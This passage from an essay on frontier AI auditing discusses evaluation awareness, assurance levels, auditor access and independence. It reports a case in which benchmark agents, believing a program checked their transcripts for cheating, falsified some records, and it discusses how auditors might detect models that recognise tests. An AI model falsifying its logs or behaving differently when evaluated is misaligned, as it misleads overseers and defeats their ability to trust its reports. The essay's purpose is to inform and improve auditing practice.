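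Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models often know when someone is evaluating them. The Hugging Face investigation is a more recent example of what a model might do with that knowledge. The agents knew they were working on a benchmark and had read the paper that described it. They wrongly believed that a program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some falsified records. The falsifications it found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed others.

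A model that detects a test can distort the logs as well as the answers. Auditors can make tests harder to detect by using realistic tasks or by mixing tests with real customer requests. They can also study records of ordinary use, if the company can share them without exposing customers' private data.

White-box access might also help, since an auditor could look for activations that differ between tests and ordinary use. But anyone who builds a detector based on these differences has to show that it works on tests unlike the ones used to train it. The lie detectors in the Goyal experiment mostly failed that kind of check.

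### Proposed levels of assurance

The word "audit" now covers both a few thousand queries from outside and eleven weeks with a company's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Both of METR's investigations were far from the highest level because they had a fixed end date and relied on companies for their data.

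A scale like this would make it harder for a company to present a brief test as a thorough inspection. But a single scale fits some audits badly. Evidence from Goyal and colleagues suggests that a fairness audit with 10,000 queries and no internal access could be more accurate than one with full access and 50 queries. They recommend specifying access, data and computing power together for each purpose. An audit to detect falsified answers would then need a different level from one to measure a fairness gap.

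Another objection to deep access is that it may make auditors less independent. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small number of evaluators who work inside companies with a larger number of outsiders who see less but are freer to criticise. Even an auditor that takes no payment can be affected, as METR's worry about discouraging future invitations shows. A legal right of access would reduce the problem, because the auditor would no longer depend on being invited back.

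An audit's assurance level also doesn't determine how much of the evidence outsiders can see. METR had unusually deep access at Anthropic, yet readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods. A published assurance level would therefore be more useful with a short list: which models the auditor could query, how many queries it made, who selected the records, which questions were out of scope, and what the company removed.
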